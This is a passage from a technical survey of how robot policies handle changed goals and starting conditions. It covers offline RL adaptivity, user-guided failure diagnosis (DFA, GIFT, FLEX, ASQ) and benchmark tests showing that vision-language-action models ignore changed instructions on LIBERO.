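Later research has tried to give policies trained on fixed recordings the same ability to explore and learn from the results. *Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to Be Adaptive*, another 2022 paper by four of the five DiAMetR researchers, argued for this. *From Deployable Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a March 2026 position paper by Ni, Jain and colleagues, builds on that work, arguing that when a policy will go on improving after deployment, offline training should preserve its ability to do so.

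Most offline methods are conservative and keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because value estimates for other actions can be badly wrong. Ni and colleagues accept this conservatism for a policy that will never learn again. But if training reduces the probability of an unrecorded action to almost zero, the agent may not try it even when a new situation calls for it. Later fine-tuning may not make the action likely again, since it mostly strengthens what the policy already does.

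Some researchers want policies that remember what has happened since deployment, sometimes try actions whose results are uncertain, and change course when these fail. One way to train such policies is Bayesian. The recorded data are compatible with many possible environments, including many possible reward functions. Training maximises the average return over these environments, weighted by how plausible they are, and the agent revises the weights as it gains experience. In ordinary meta-reinforcement learning, designers instead specify the set of tasks before training.

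In the corridor, suppose that every recording runs from cell 3 to a reward of 1 in cell 5, and that there is a 10% chance of an unrecorded reward of 3 in cell 1. A conservative policy goes right and earns 0.9 per episode. Going left first earns 2.7 if the larger reward exists and 0.59 if it does not, an average of 0.80, so exploring is worse when there is only one episode. With two episodes, the robot can use what it learned in the first to choose its direction in the second, and exploring earns an expected total of 1.88, compared with 1.80 for always going right. The best policy to learn from the same recordings therefore depends on how long the robot can use new experience.

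A robot that tries uncertain actions may break something. Ni and colleagues accept that conservatism makes sense for direct deployment where mistakes are costly, but say that adaptive policies can still avoid risk. They find leaving adaptation to ordinary reinforcement learning after deployment reasonable when trials are plentiful, but not when they are few or expensive, as they usually are for physical robots.

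The proposal still lacks strong evidence. Ni and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They note that earlier tests of adaptability mostly used very simple decision problems or small changes to a task. Current offline benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves with experience. Relaxing conservatism also brings back the problem of overestimated values, and computing the exact weights over possible environments is usually infeasible.

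Memory alone does not make up for missing rewards. Ni and colleagues describe agents that improve without an explicit reward when they are uncertain about how the world works, because their observations can resolve that uncertainty. A robot can adapt to a slippery floor this way, but not to an owner who now wants the plate, because it cannot observe what the owner wants.

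## Asking the user which changes matter

The robot cannot observe what its owner wants. It can ask, but it is hard to know what to ask about. An owner who sends the robot for a mug and watches it crash into the coffee table cannot tell whether the table, the mug's position or the mug's material caused the crash. The objective may also have changed. Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), a method from Peng and colleagues, first searches for a likely cause of the failure and then asks the owner whether that one feature matters.

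### One glass mug and two rewards

Suppose the glass mug from the first section is close to the robot, and a ceramic mug, a kind the robot trained with, is farther away. If the owner counts both as mugs, the robot should fetch the nearer one, just as it would if both were ceramic. Material is then irrelevant to the task, and the policy should ignore it.

If the owner thinks of a glass vessel as a cup rather than a mug, the robot should go past it to the ceramic mug. Material then matters to the task, and the policy should act differently when the nearer vessel is glass rather than ceramic. The camera image is the same whether or not the owner makes this distinction, so more training on images cannot settle whether the policy should treat glass and ceramic vessels differently.

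*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) trains vision-language-action models to keep their action probabilities nearly the same when the table's texture changes or a distracting object disappears, but to change them when the target object is in a different pose. The designers decide which changes the model should ignore and which it should react to. That works for table textures, but the designers of a household robot cannot decide for every owner what counts as a mug.

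The owner's answer also determines how much training data a single demonstration can provide. Data augmentation copies a demonstration, changes something in the images and keeps the recorded actions. It can turn one demonstration with a glass mug into correct demonstrations for steel, plastic and ceramic mugs if material is irrelevant, but if it matters, the robot learns from those copies to bring the wrong mugs.

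### From a crash to a question

DFA works as follows:

1. The robot runs its policy from the new starting scene, and the user says whether it succeeded.
2. After a failure, the user demonstrates the task once from the same start.
3. A program edits features of the scene, such as an object's colour or shape, and runs the unchanged policy in each edited scene. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did.
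4. The user sees the result next to the failed attempt, checks the diagnosis and says whether the edited feature matters for the task.
5. If it does not matter, the program copies the demonstration with every possible value of that feature and fine-tunes the policy on the copies. If it does matter, the policy learns only from the original demonstration.

The run in the edited scene is a counterfactual demonstration. It shows what the policy would have done if, say, the mug had been ceramic.

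To state the search exactly, write φᵢⱼ for feature j of object i in the real scene and φᵢⱼ(e) for the same feature after an edit e. The policy's action at step t in the edited scene is aₜ(e), and the user's demonstrated action is hₜ. The program solves

minₑ Σᵢⱼ 1[φᵢⱼ(e) ≠ φᵢⱼ], subject to |aₜ(e) − hₜ| < ε at every step t

where 1[…] equals 1 if the feature has changed and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the changes. If turning glass into ceramic is enough, the count is 1, and an edit that also recolours the coffee table loses with a count of 2. Without the minimisation, the program could replace the whole scene with one from training. The policy would probably succeed there, but the user would learn nothing about the cause.

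The constraint compares actions, not results. If the user goes round the left of the table but the policy would have gone round the right to fetch a ceramic mug, the search rejects the correct edit. Peng and colleagues mention that one could compare whole trajectories instead. That could allow for differences in timing, though probably not for a different route.

### What people could diagnose

Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated domains. In 2D Navigation, an agent moves across an empty square to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on another, and objects come in 29 shapes and 81 colours. After training, the experimenters changed an object's colour or shape, added a distracting object, or changed something the program could not edit, such as the goal's position.

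A pilot study tested whether people need help picking the features that matter. Five participants each tried this on five VIMA tasks without seeing a counterfactual, and none did better than chance. Two picked too many features because they were unsure how the features affected the robot. When told to put a flower on a pan, they included the colours of both objects as well as the shapes. The other three picked too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the colour of the goal but not its shape, because it did not occur to them that the goal could be anything but a pan.

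In the main study, 20 people each completed 12 tasks, giving 240 responses. They identified the changed feature significantly more often with counterfactuals than from the failed behaviour alone (p < 0.001 in every domain). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most features to choose from.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence a little, because Peng and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which assumes independent responses, and each person gave 12. They call the study a between-subject experiment, in which different people see different conditions, but they describe showing each failure first without the counterfactual and then with it. If the same people saw both versions, part of the improvement may come from the chance to think again.

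A later study with separate groups makes it less likely that this explanation is sufficient. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), 70 people watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a game. Unlike the policies in DFA, this agent had learned by reinforcement learning. The experimenters had moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to name the object and what had happened to it. One group also saw generated images of what the scene should have looked like for the agent to choose the right action. This group answered correctly in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the other group. The chance of guessing correctly was 1 in 16.

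The images came from a reverse world model, a network that predicts the previous state from an action and the state that followed. It does not need a list of editable features or a search through them, but it can only generate scenes like those the agent trained on. Even with the images, only 27% of people named the cause of the failure when the missing object was not needed for the recipe. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could then correct the scene themselves, for instance by returning an object to its old place, but did not test this.

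### Whether the feature matters

Besides naming the cause, users in DFA judge whether the changed feature matters to the task. In tasks where it did matter to the assigned reward, such as "go to the blue object", participants correctly rejected a counterfactual showing a red object 79% of the time. They answered differently in the matching tasks where the feature did not matter (p < 0.001), so they were applying the assigned reward rather than treating every change alike.

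Wrongly saying that a feature is irrelevant can do more harm than wrongly saying that it matters. In the remaining 21% of cases, DFA would copy the demonstration in every colour and train the robot to ignore the colour its user cared about. A user who wrongly says that a feature matters only leaves the robot with fewer examples. It would therefore make sense to ask the user for confirmation before treating a feature as irrelevant, at least where a mistake could do serious harm.

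The experimenters also told participants which reward to use, so the 79% measures how well people apply a written rule to a new scene. An owner with a real glass mug might find the question easier, because the preference is their own, or harder, because they have never thought about it.

An oracle, a program that already knew the right behaviour, supplied the demonstrations. A person's demonstration would be less exact, so with a small ε there might be no edit that matches it. The search tried every possible value, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Four VIMA objects allow about 430 changes to a single feature but about 30 trillion combinations of shapes and colours. Peng and colleagues shortened the search by first checking whether an object's presence affected the policy. They also suggest learning from earlier tasks which edits to try first.

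The program also had a list of editable features and a way to redraw the scene with any of them changed. If the robot crashed because of a reflection in the glass, and reflections were not on the list, the search would find nothing or identify the wrong cause. The answers are also coarse. A user can say whether colour matters, but not that blue and green are acceptable and red is not.

Fine-tuning worked better when the diagnosis was more accurate, but no participant retrained a robot. Peng and colleagues augmented the correct feature as often as participants had identified it and a random feature otherwise, then tested the resulting policies. They did this only for changes that did not matter to the user. If an owner now wants the plate instead of the mug, DFA prevents harmful copies, but the robot still has to learn the new task from one demonstration. The experiments do not show how well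 it would learn it.

These policies learned by imitation, but DFA treats the policy as a black box, so the same diagnosis could work for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning would still rely on imitating the user's demonstration.

### Inferring intent from earlier demonstrations

DFA needs a demonstration and an answer after each failure. *GIFT* (Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards; Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) is meant to avoid asking again. It uses a language model to infer what a person was trying to achieve in earlier demonstrations, then applies that intent to objects the robot has never handled.

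In their example, someone packing for an art class shows the robot how to put a paintbrush in a bag. Later the table holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The person wants to pack art supplies, but a reward learned from the demonstration may amount to "pack the paintbrush", which gives no useful score for clay. As with the glass mug, relevance depends on the objective, because clay would be irrelevant to someone collecting only painting supplies.

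GIFT starts with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the gripper's distance from each object, and training picks weights that make the demonstrated movements more probable than the alternatives. These weights then stay fixed. The language model, GPT-4o, does the rest in three calls:

1. It compares demonstrations with default movements in the same scene, such as the shortest path, and lists three possible motives in order of likelihood.
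2. It turns the motives into questions that group the objects, in the style of "is this a fruit?".
3. It matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor.

If clay matches the paintbrush, the program scores a movement with clay as if the robot were holding the paintbrush. The reward of a new trajectory ξ′ is R(f(ξ′)), where R is the old reward and f replaces the new objects with their matches but leaves the robot's own position unchanged. Amin and colleagues run the matching ten times and keep the most common answer, since the model's output varies.

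### How well the matching works

Amin and colleagues tested four tasks in simulation, using more than 50 objects split into training and test sets. The robot had to carry drinks without passing water-sensitive objects, sweep paper away from a spill, pack a backpack or fill a drawer. The last two tasks each had two versions, such as packing art supplies or reading material.

The experiments compared GIFT with matching by appearance, matching by the similarity of text descriptions, and GPT-4o without the inferred intent. They measured how often the reward preferred the better of two trajectories. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two. These are good results for a reward that received no further training, but they don't measure how often a robot completes the task.

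The other methods' mistakes help explain the gap. A broomstick looks like a paintbrush, and the word "toothbrush" resembles "paintbrush", so both can end up in the bag. Clay resembles a paintbrush in neither way, so it can be left out. Amin and colleagues also gave the appearance and text methods the best possible similarity threshold, chosen using the correct answers, but this only replaced one kind of error with another. GPT-4o without the intent missed many relevant objects, which suggests that the inferred intent helped, not just the model's general knowledge.

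Amin and colleagues recorded demonstrations of two tasks on a real robot arm and used GIFT to score candidate movements, each with a different unseen object. GIFT ranked the clay first when the person was packing art supplies and an iPhone first when the person was storing valuables. This is a small test of whether GIFT can still infer intent from real demonstrations, since it compared only four objects at a time.

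A mathematical bound gives limited reassurance about the matching. Let K be the similarity of two states given the intent, from 0 to 1. If their rewards never differ by more than L(1 − K), matching changes a trajectory's total reward by at most L times the sum of 1 − K over its steps. In the actual program, the language model only accepts or rejects a match, so K is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero for every accepted match, including a toothbrush matched to a paintbrush. The assumption about rewards is false for that match, and the bound can't be used to detect the error. Amin and colleagues present the bound as intuition for this version of the method and suggest graded similarity scores to satisfy the assumption.

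The inferred intent can also be too broad or too narrow. A paintbrush and a sketchbook in a bag fit "art supplies", "school things" and "light objects", much as the CoinRun agent's training levels fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's level of abstraction varies unpredictably and that GIFT does not measure its confidence or abstain when confidence is low. In their experiments, they also gave the model clean text descriptions of the objects, which a robot would have to produce from camera images.

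GIFT mainly addresses initial-state shifts in which new objects appear. If the owner packs for a swimming lesson next week, the old demonstrations would still lead the robot to pack art supplies, so it needs new demonstrations. A language model could classify a glass mug as a mug, which would be right for most owners, but an owner who disagrees can't say so until the robot has brought the wrong thing.

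### Instructions, corrections and better questions

Instructions can narrow down the intent. In the method of Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, a language model reads an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene matter. Training then adds a penalty

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with entry j disturbed) − r(s)|

where mⱼ is 1 if entry j matters and 0 if not. The penalty makes the learned reward r insensitive to whatever the model marked as irrelevant. A version without the marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

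With clear instructions, the model marked every relevant entry, but about a fifth of its marks were on irrelevant ones. With vague instructions such as "stay away", nearly half its marks were wrong and it missed 9% of the relevant entries. Hwang and colleagues had a language model clarify vague instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. This reduced the wrong marks to about 30%, but the model then missed about 12% of the relevant entries. Missing a relevant entry is the more dangerous error, as in DFA, because training then teaches the reward to ignore something the user cares about.

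*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets the user correct the robot after deployment. Its method, FLEX, turns a remark like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" into up to three edits to the features in the reward. Here it adds a feature for distance from the laptop, extends that feature to all electronics, and removes a feature for an irrelevant bowl. Demonstrations then determine each feature's weight. In a grid world where all three edits were necessary, FLEX achieved a normalised reward of 0.99, where 1 is optimal. A method that only added features achieved 0.69, and a language model that rewrote the whole feature list at once achieved 0.78.

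Twelve people tried FLEX in simulation and rated it higher than two other methods for understanding their intent. The experimenters again chose the preferences, which were ones most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also doesn't account for degree, so "stay even further away" does not give the laptop more weight.

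A robot can instead tell the user which feature it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who demonstrates carrying coffee at varying distances from a laptop. The distance may not matter to this person, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a demonstration τ as proportional to

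exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is a feature, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstration contains no information about θᵢ. Their method, ASQ, finds features that vary more than they would if the person had attended to them. It then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations.

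Twelve people gave a real robot arm new demonstrations under three conditions. The demonstrations raised the normalised reward by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when people got no guidance and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's own behaviour. The differences are small but statistically clear, and the lack of benefit from watching fits DFA's pilot, where people could not diagnose the robot from its behaviour. However, the robot always named the right feature in this study, and the learning method gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations, so the gain is what one could expect from a correct diagnosis.

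| Method | What the user supplies | What decides relevance |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | A verdict on each attempt, a demonstration after a failure and an answer about one feature | The user's answer |
| GIFT | Demonstrations before the change | A language model's reading of the demonstrations |
| Masked IRL | Demonstrations with instructions | A language model's reading of both |
| FLEX | A correction in words and demonstrations | A language model's reading of the correction |
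| ASQ | Demonstrations, then more of them for a named feature | The later demonstrations, after a language model has filtered the features |

GIFT requires the least from the user after deployment, and DFA gives the user the most direct say. ASQ comes close to DFA, but in cluttered scenes it first uses GPT-5.2 to remove features that a typical person would not care about, so a user who does care about one of them is never asked about it. A language model can save the user a lot of work on preferences most people share, such as keeping drinks away from electronics. It is least reliable on personal matters, such as whether a glass vessel is a mug, and answering a single question about those takes little effort.

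### Relevance without a question

Some methods for handling clutter don't ask the user what matters. *TransMASK* (2026) uses no language model and infers relevance from demonstrations, assuming that an expert's actions depend only on the relevant parts of the scene. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) uses the user's instruction. If the instruction is "put spoon on towel", the program keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot arm in the camera image and paints over distracting objects before passing the image to the policy.

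*StageCraft* (2026) uses a vision-language model to infer from the policy's earlier successes and failures which objects disrupt it. The robot then rearranges the scene only if necessary. This resembles DFA's diagnosis, but *StageCraft* doesn't then ask the user which changes matter. An object that confuses the policy may still matter to its owner, who may not want it moved.

People also leave out of their instructions most of what they take for granted. Someone who asks for a spoon to be put on a towel will not mention the full glass of water beside it, and a policy that cannot see the glass may knock it over. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) points out that a change of task can make a previously irrelevant object critical for safety, and that methods that learned in training to ignore such objects often fail when this happens.

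## Vision-language-action models with changed arm poses and changed instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) receive their objective in words, so a user who wants the plate instead of the mug can type a new instruction. If the arm starts in an unusual pose, the cameras and joint sensors detect it. Unlike the uninformed robot in the corridor, a VLA therefore gets the information it needs after either change, but whether it uses this information depends on its training. Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, and the demonstrations often pair a scene with only one task and one starting pose.

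Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites of ten. In the Object suite, the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In the Spatial suite, it moves a bowl from a named place to a plate. The Long suite has tasks with several steps. In these three suites, a model can usually tell the task from the scene alone. In the Goal suite, the tasks share a scene, so the model needs the instruction to tell which one to do. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny changes in the objects' positions. A model can therefore score above 90% by repeating what it learned in training.

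In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven things, one at a time: the arm's starting pose, the object layout, the instruction's wording, the camera viewpoint, the lighting, the background textures and the image sharpness. Some of these changes shift the initial state, but every variant keeps the original objective, as *Afford-VLA* (2026) notes. Fei and colleagues tested changed objectives separately.

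The evaluation covered ten models on 14,000 variants. The table shows success rates for eight of them and leaves out two other versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA. Only RIPT-VLA's training included reinforcement learning.

| Model | Unchanged | New arm pose | New layout | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
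| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 41.1% | 63.9% | 67.0% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 30.2% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 36.7% | 76.5% | 80.1% |

### Unfamiliar arm poses

To change the arm's pose, Fei and colleagues randomly shifted its initial joint angles by magnitudes of 0.1 to 0.5. Taken as radians, the simulator's usual unit, these shifts are about 6 to 29 degrees. Averaged over the ten models, success fell by 60 percentage points, compared with 30 for new layouts and 25 for reworded instructions. Only new camera viewpoints lowered success more, by 62 points. As in the grid world, the changes have no common scale, but a 29-degree turn is modest for an arm whose task and surroundings stay the same.

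A likely explanation is that the demonstrations cover too few arm positions. If they all start from nearly the same pose, the model learns what to do only within a narrow range of positions. The humanoids that trained from a single lying pose had a similar problem, but they practised by trial and error and so strayed into other positions, whereas a model that learns by imitation is trained only on the states that the demonstrator visited.

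Small errors in movement can be enough to make a vision-language-action model fail. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the actions of π0, which succeeded in 96.0% of attempts without noise. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum allowed value cut success to 52.4%, and at 5% the model failed completely. One wrong movement can take the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, where the next movement is likely to be worse.

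The models do use vision, though, rather than simply replaying a recorded movement. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the main camera and left the wrist camera working, some models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. But the models apparently don't use vision well enough to correct for an unfamiliar start.

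Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found lower success than the separate effects would predict if they were independent. Suppose that a new arm pose alone cuts a model's success from 97% to 40%, and a new camera angle alone cuts it to 60%. If the effects were independent, success with both changes would be 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.97, or about 25%. A household robot will often face several changes together, so testing one change at a time probably makes these models look more reliable than they are.

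### Extra objects and moved objects

The layout score combines the effects of adding distracting objects to the scene, which are irrelevant to the task, and moving the target, which means the arm has to reach somewhere else. Several models, including π0 and RIPT-VLA, did well with the distractors, but performance dropped sharply when the target moved.

Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness when they moved the target by measured distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual position. π0.5, the successor to π0, still succeeded sometimes when the target moved up to about 0.4 units. The arm tended to reach for the old position. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle had been.

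A model's success rate on changed layouts therefore depends heavily on how many variants move the target and how far. A model could score well by ignoring distractors and still fail when the target mug is moved to the other side of the table.

### What a reworded instruction can reveal

Fei and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the instructions. Some versions added irrelevant remarks, some required more reasoning, and some described objects without naming them, so that a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food". The task stayed the same, so a robot that succeeds may have understood the new instruction, or it may have ignored it and done what it always does in that scene.

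Other instructions can help to separate these explanations:

| Instruction | A model that follows it | A model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Does the usual task | Does the usual task |
| Blank | Has only the scene to go by | Does the usual task |
| A different task in the same scene | Does the new task | Does the usual task |

Success with a blank instruction shows that a model can do the task without being told to, but not that it would ignore an instruction. If a scene appeared with only one task in training, guessing that task is sensible when there is no instruction. Only the test in the last row gives an instruction for a different task from the one the scene suggests.

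That row is also the only one with an objective shift. By the film test from the first section, the same video of the robot lifting the alphabet soup counts as a success under the original instruction but as a failure once the user asks for tomato sauce.

### Blank and nonsensical instructions

With blank instructions, Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran a similar test and give exact figures:

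| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Average with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 94.2% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% | 96.9% |

The Goal suite shows what happens when the scene does not give away the task. A robot that did the same task every time would succeed in one task out of ten, or 10%, which is almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 achieved. (Fei and colleagues report a marked drop only on the Long suite. Fang and colleagues' pattern fits the design of the suites better, since a blank instruction gives the robot no way to choose among the Goal tasks.)

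When Zhou and colleagues replaced instructions with strings such as "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements as before. In another test, they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, and the robot picked up the soup. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

### A different task in the same scene

When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero. In one case the instruction was to pick up butter, but the arm picked up alphabet soup, as it had in training. Both items are targets in the Object suite, so the model had learned to pick up each one, though in different scenes.

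Zhou and colleagues also changed the tasks and saw success nearly collapse, but their changes can introduce new objects along with new goals. An initial-state shift can therefore contribute to the failure. Fang and colleagues built a cleaner test, LIBERO-CF, which assigns new tasks to the original scene layouts. (One of its four suites uses unfamiliar objects.) They recorded whether the robot completed the new task and whether it completed the old one instead:

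| Model | Touches new target | Completes new task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column is the most informative because it shows robots skilfully completing a task the user did not ask for. This resembles the CoinRun agent's goal failure, except that here the user told the robot what to do.

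If a scene always came with the same instruction in training, the model could do equally well by following the instruction or by recognising the scene. The model may have seen the instruction "tomato sauce" in another scene, but not in this one.

Fang and colleagues tested whether the old target attracts the robot by removing it from one group of scenes. Average success on the new instructions doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%. For π0.5, it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The old target therefore accounts for a large part of the failure, but π0.5 still failed almost half the time without it, so difficulty with the new task must also contribute.

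### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that works during deployment. At each step they compute one action with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

a = a₀ + ω (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω scales the instruction's effect. Suppose the soup is on the left and the tomato sauce is on the right. Without an instruction, the model moves the arm 4 cm left. When the user asks for the sauce, it moves the arm only 1 cm left, so the instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right but doesn't reverse it. With ω = 1.5, the value *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) used for this method, the result is −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, or 0.5 cm to the right.

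The best version uses a separately trained vision-only model for a₀. It raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered its completion of the old ones from 60.9% to 36.2%. More attempts ended with neither task done, so the method is better at stopping the old behaviour than at producing the new one. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. This is expected from the formula, because if the instruction doesn't affect the action, a₁ − a₀ is zero and no value of ω can help.

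### How much the wording matters

Published papers seem to disagree about how much the wording of instructions affects these models. Fei and colleagues call the effect minor, but Zhou and colleagues describe "severe sensitivity to even minimal instruction paraphrasing". Zhou and colleagues also report, however, that robots act on nonsense as if it were the usual instruction. Guo and colleagues found that π0's success rate fell from 96.0% to 78.7% when they changed individual words, to 84.7% when they changed the sentence structure, and to 79.2% when they added ambiguous or distracting text.

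Guo and colleagues' drops of 11 to 17 points are smaller than the 33 points that π0 lost in Fei and colleagues' test. Both groups measured success rates for π0 on LIBERO tasks, so the type of model and the metric probably don't explain the difference. The rewordings are a more likely cause, because replacing "plate" with a roundabout description makes an instruction harder for a model to follow than replacing one verb with another.

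The loss also depended on the model in Fei and colleagues' results, with OpenVLA losing 50 points and OpenVLA-OFT only 16. They judge the effect of wording to be minor because most of the other six changes did more damage on average. But an average loss of 25 points is still large for a user who has only phrased a request differently.

A model can also be sensitive to an instruction's wording without following the instruction. π0 lost a third of its successes when the wording changed and most of them when the instruction was blank, so the words clearly affect its actions. But it completed 9.6% of the new tasks in LIBERO-CF. An unfamiliar instruction may disrupt the model's movements without guiding them toward the new task. Outside the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT comes closer to ignoring the instruction, so rewording affects it less, but it is almost useless when the user wants a different task.

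A model's sensitivity to rewording, whether low or high, therefore does not show that it understands or follows instructions. Only giving it an instruction for a different task can test this.

### Training on more varied scenes

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with new viewpoints, lighting, textures, distractors, image noise and wordings. They tested it on the 10,030 variants that remained in the benchmark after they removed tasks that most models could solve.

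| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| All seven changes | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The gain was largest for camera viewpoints, where the new data included angles close to those in the test. Performance with changed arm poses improved much less, and the training data contained no new poses. Fei and colleagues produced the data by replaying recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded. Replaying works when the wallpaper changes, but the same movements from a different starting pose would usually miss the object. The data included no moved targets for the same reason. Covering these cases would take new demonstrations or a policy that practises from many starting poses, as the humanoids did.

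The additional wordings also do not stop a model from ignoring instructions. If each scene still has only one task, the model can fit the training data without using the instruction.

### Training for the same action

RobustVLA, Guo and colleagues' method, uses altered inputs more deliberately. An alteration that leaves the task unchanged should also leave the right action unchanged, so they train the model to produce the recorded action for both versions. If o stands for the camera images and the instruction, a for the recorded action and L for the ordinary training loss, the new loss is

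L(o, a) + L(ω(o), a) + max_δ L(o, a + δ)

The second term trains the model on an altered input ω(o). The third adds a small error δ, the one the model currently handles worst, to the recorded action. This prepares the robot for imprecise movements.

To choose which alteration to train on, the program gives each one the score

rᵢ + α √(log n / nᵢ)

where rᵢ is how much alteration i has recently increased the loss, n is the number of training steps so far, nᵢ is how often the program has chosen i, and α is a constant. The score favours alterations that do a lot of harm and those that the program has rarely tried.

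On π0, this raised the success rate from 78.7% to 91.3% with changed words and from 84.7% to 93.9% with changed sentence structure. With ambiguous or distracting text, it rose only one point, to 80.2%. Across all 17 disturbances that Guo and colleagues tested, average success rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbance stayed almost the same. Variety alone did not have this effect, since training on randomly chosen alterations instead lowered success with distracting text to 56.7%.

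However, a model that ignored its instruction entirely would satisfy the second term perfectly, because it would give the same action for every rewording. None of the 17 disturbances changes the task, so the results cannot show whether the model has learned to understand instructions better or to ignore them. Training would also need pairs in which the scene stays the same but a different instruction requires a different action. *CounterAlign* (2026) goes in this direction by adding counterfactual supervision to π0.5, and aims to make the model interpret its instruction instead of memorising a mapping to actions.

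### Separating the task from the arm

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, change the structure of the model instead. Their w²VLA receives a command in two parts, an object and a skill, such as "banana" and "rotate by 90 degrees". It processes them in separate steps:

1. A network turns the arm's recent joint readings into an internal state h and adds information from the camera image.
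2. A frozen vision-language model compares each patch of the image with the name of the object. The resulting heatmap, which shows where the object is, adjusts h.
3. The name of the skill, which shows what to do there, adjusts h again.
4. A last network turns h into movements.

Each adjustment has the form γh + β, where γ and β depend on either the heatmap alone or the skill alone. The arm's starting pose affects h but not the description of the task. Tsagkas and colleagues also hide the camera features in half of the training examples, so the model can't rely on an object's appearance to infer the skill.

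An experiment on a real arm compared three VLAs on pairings of skill and object that were absent from the demonstrations. In one scenario, the demonstrations showed the robot rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm. The user then asked the robot to rotate the banana or move the carrot. Each attempt could earn three points, for the right object, the right skill and a completed task. Over four such scenarios, w²VLA earned 91.7% of the points, π0.5 earned 38.2% and OTTER, a small VLA with a similar frozen vision-language model, earned 30.6%. On the skill-object pairs shown in the demonstrations, all three scored about 95%.

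π0.5 and OTTER usually went to the right object and then did what they had learned to do with it, which earns one point out of three. The banana and the carrot lay in the same scene during training, so the models needed the instruction to choose between them. Once they had chosen, the object determined the skill, and they could ignore the rest of the sentence. The models seem to have learned to use just the part of the instruction that training made necessary.

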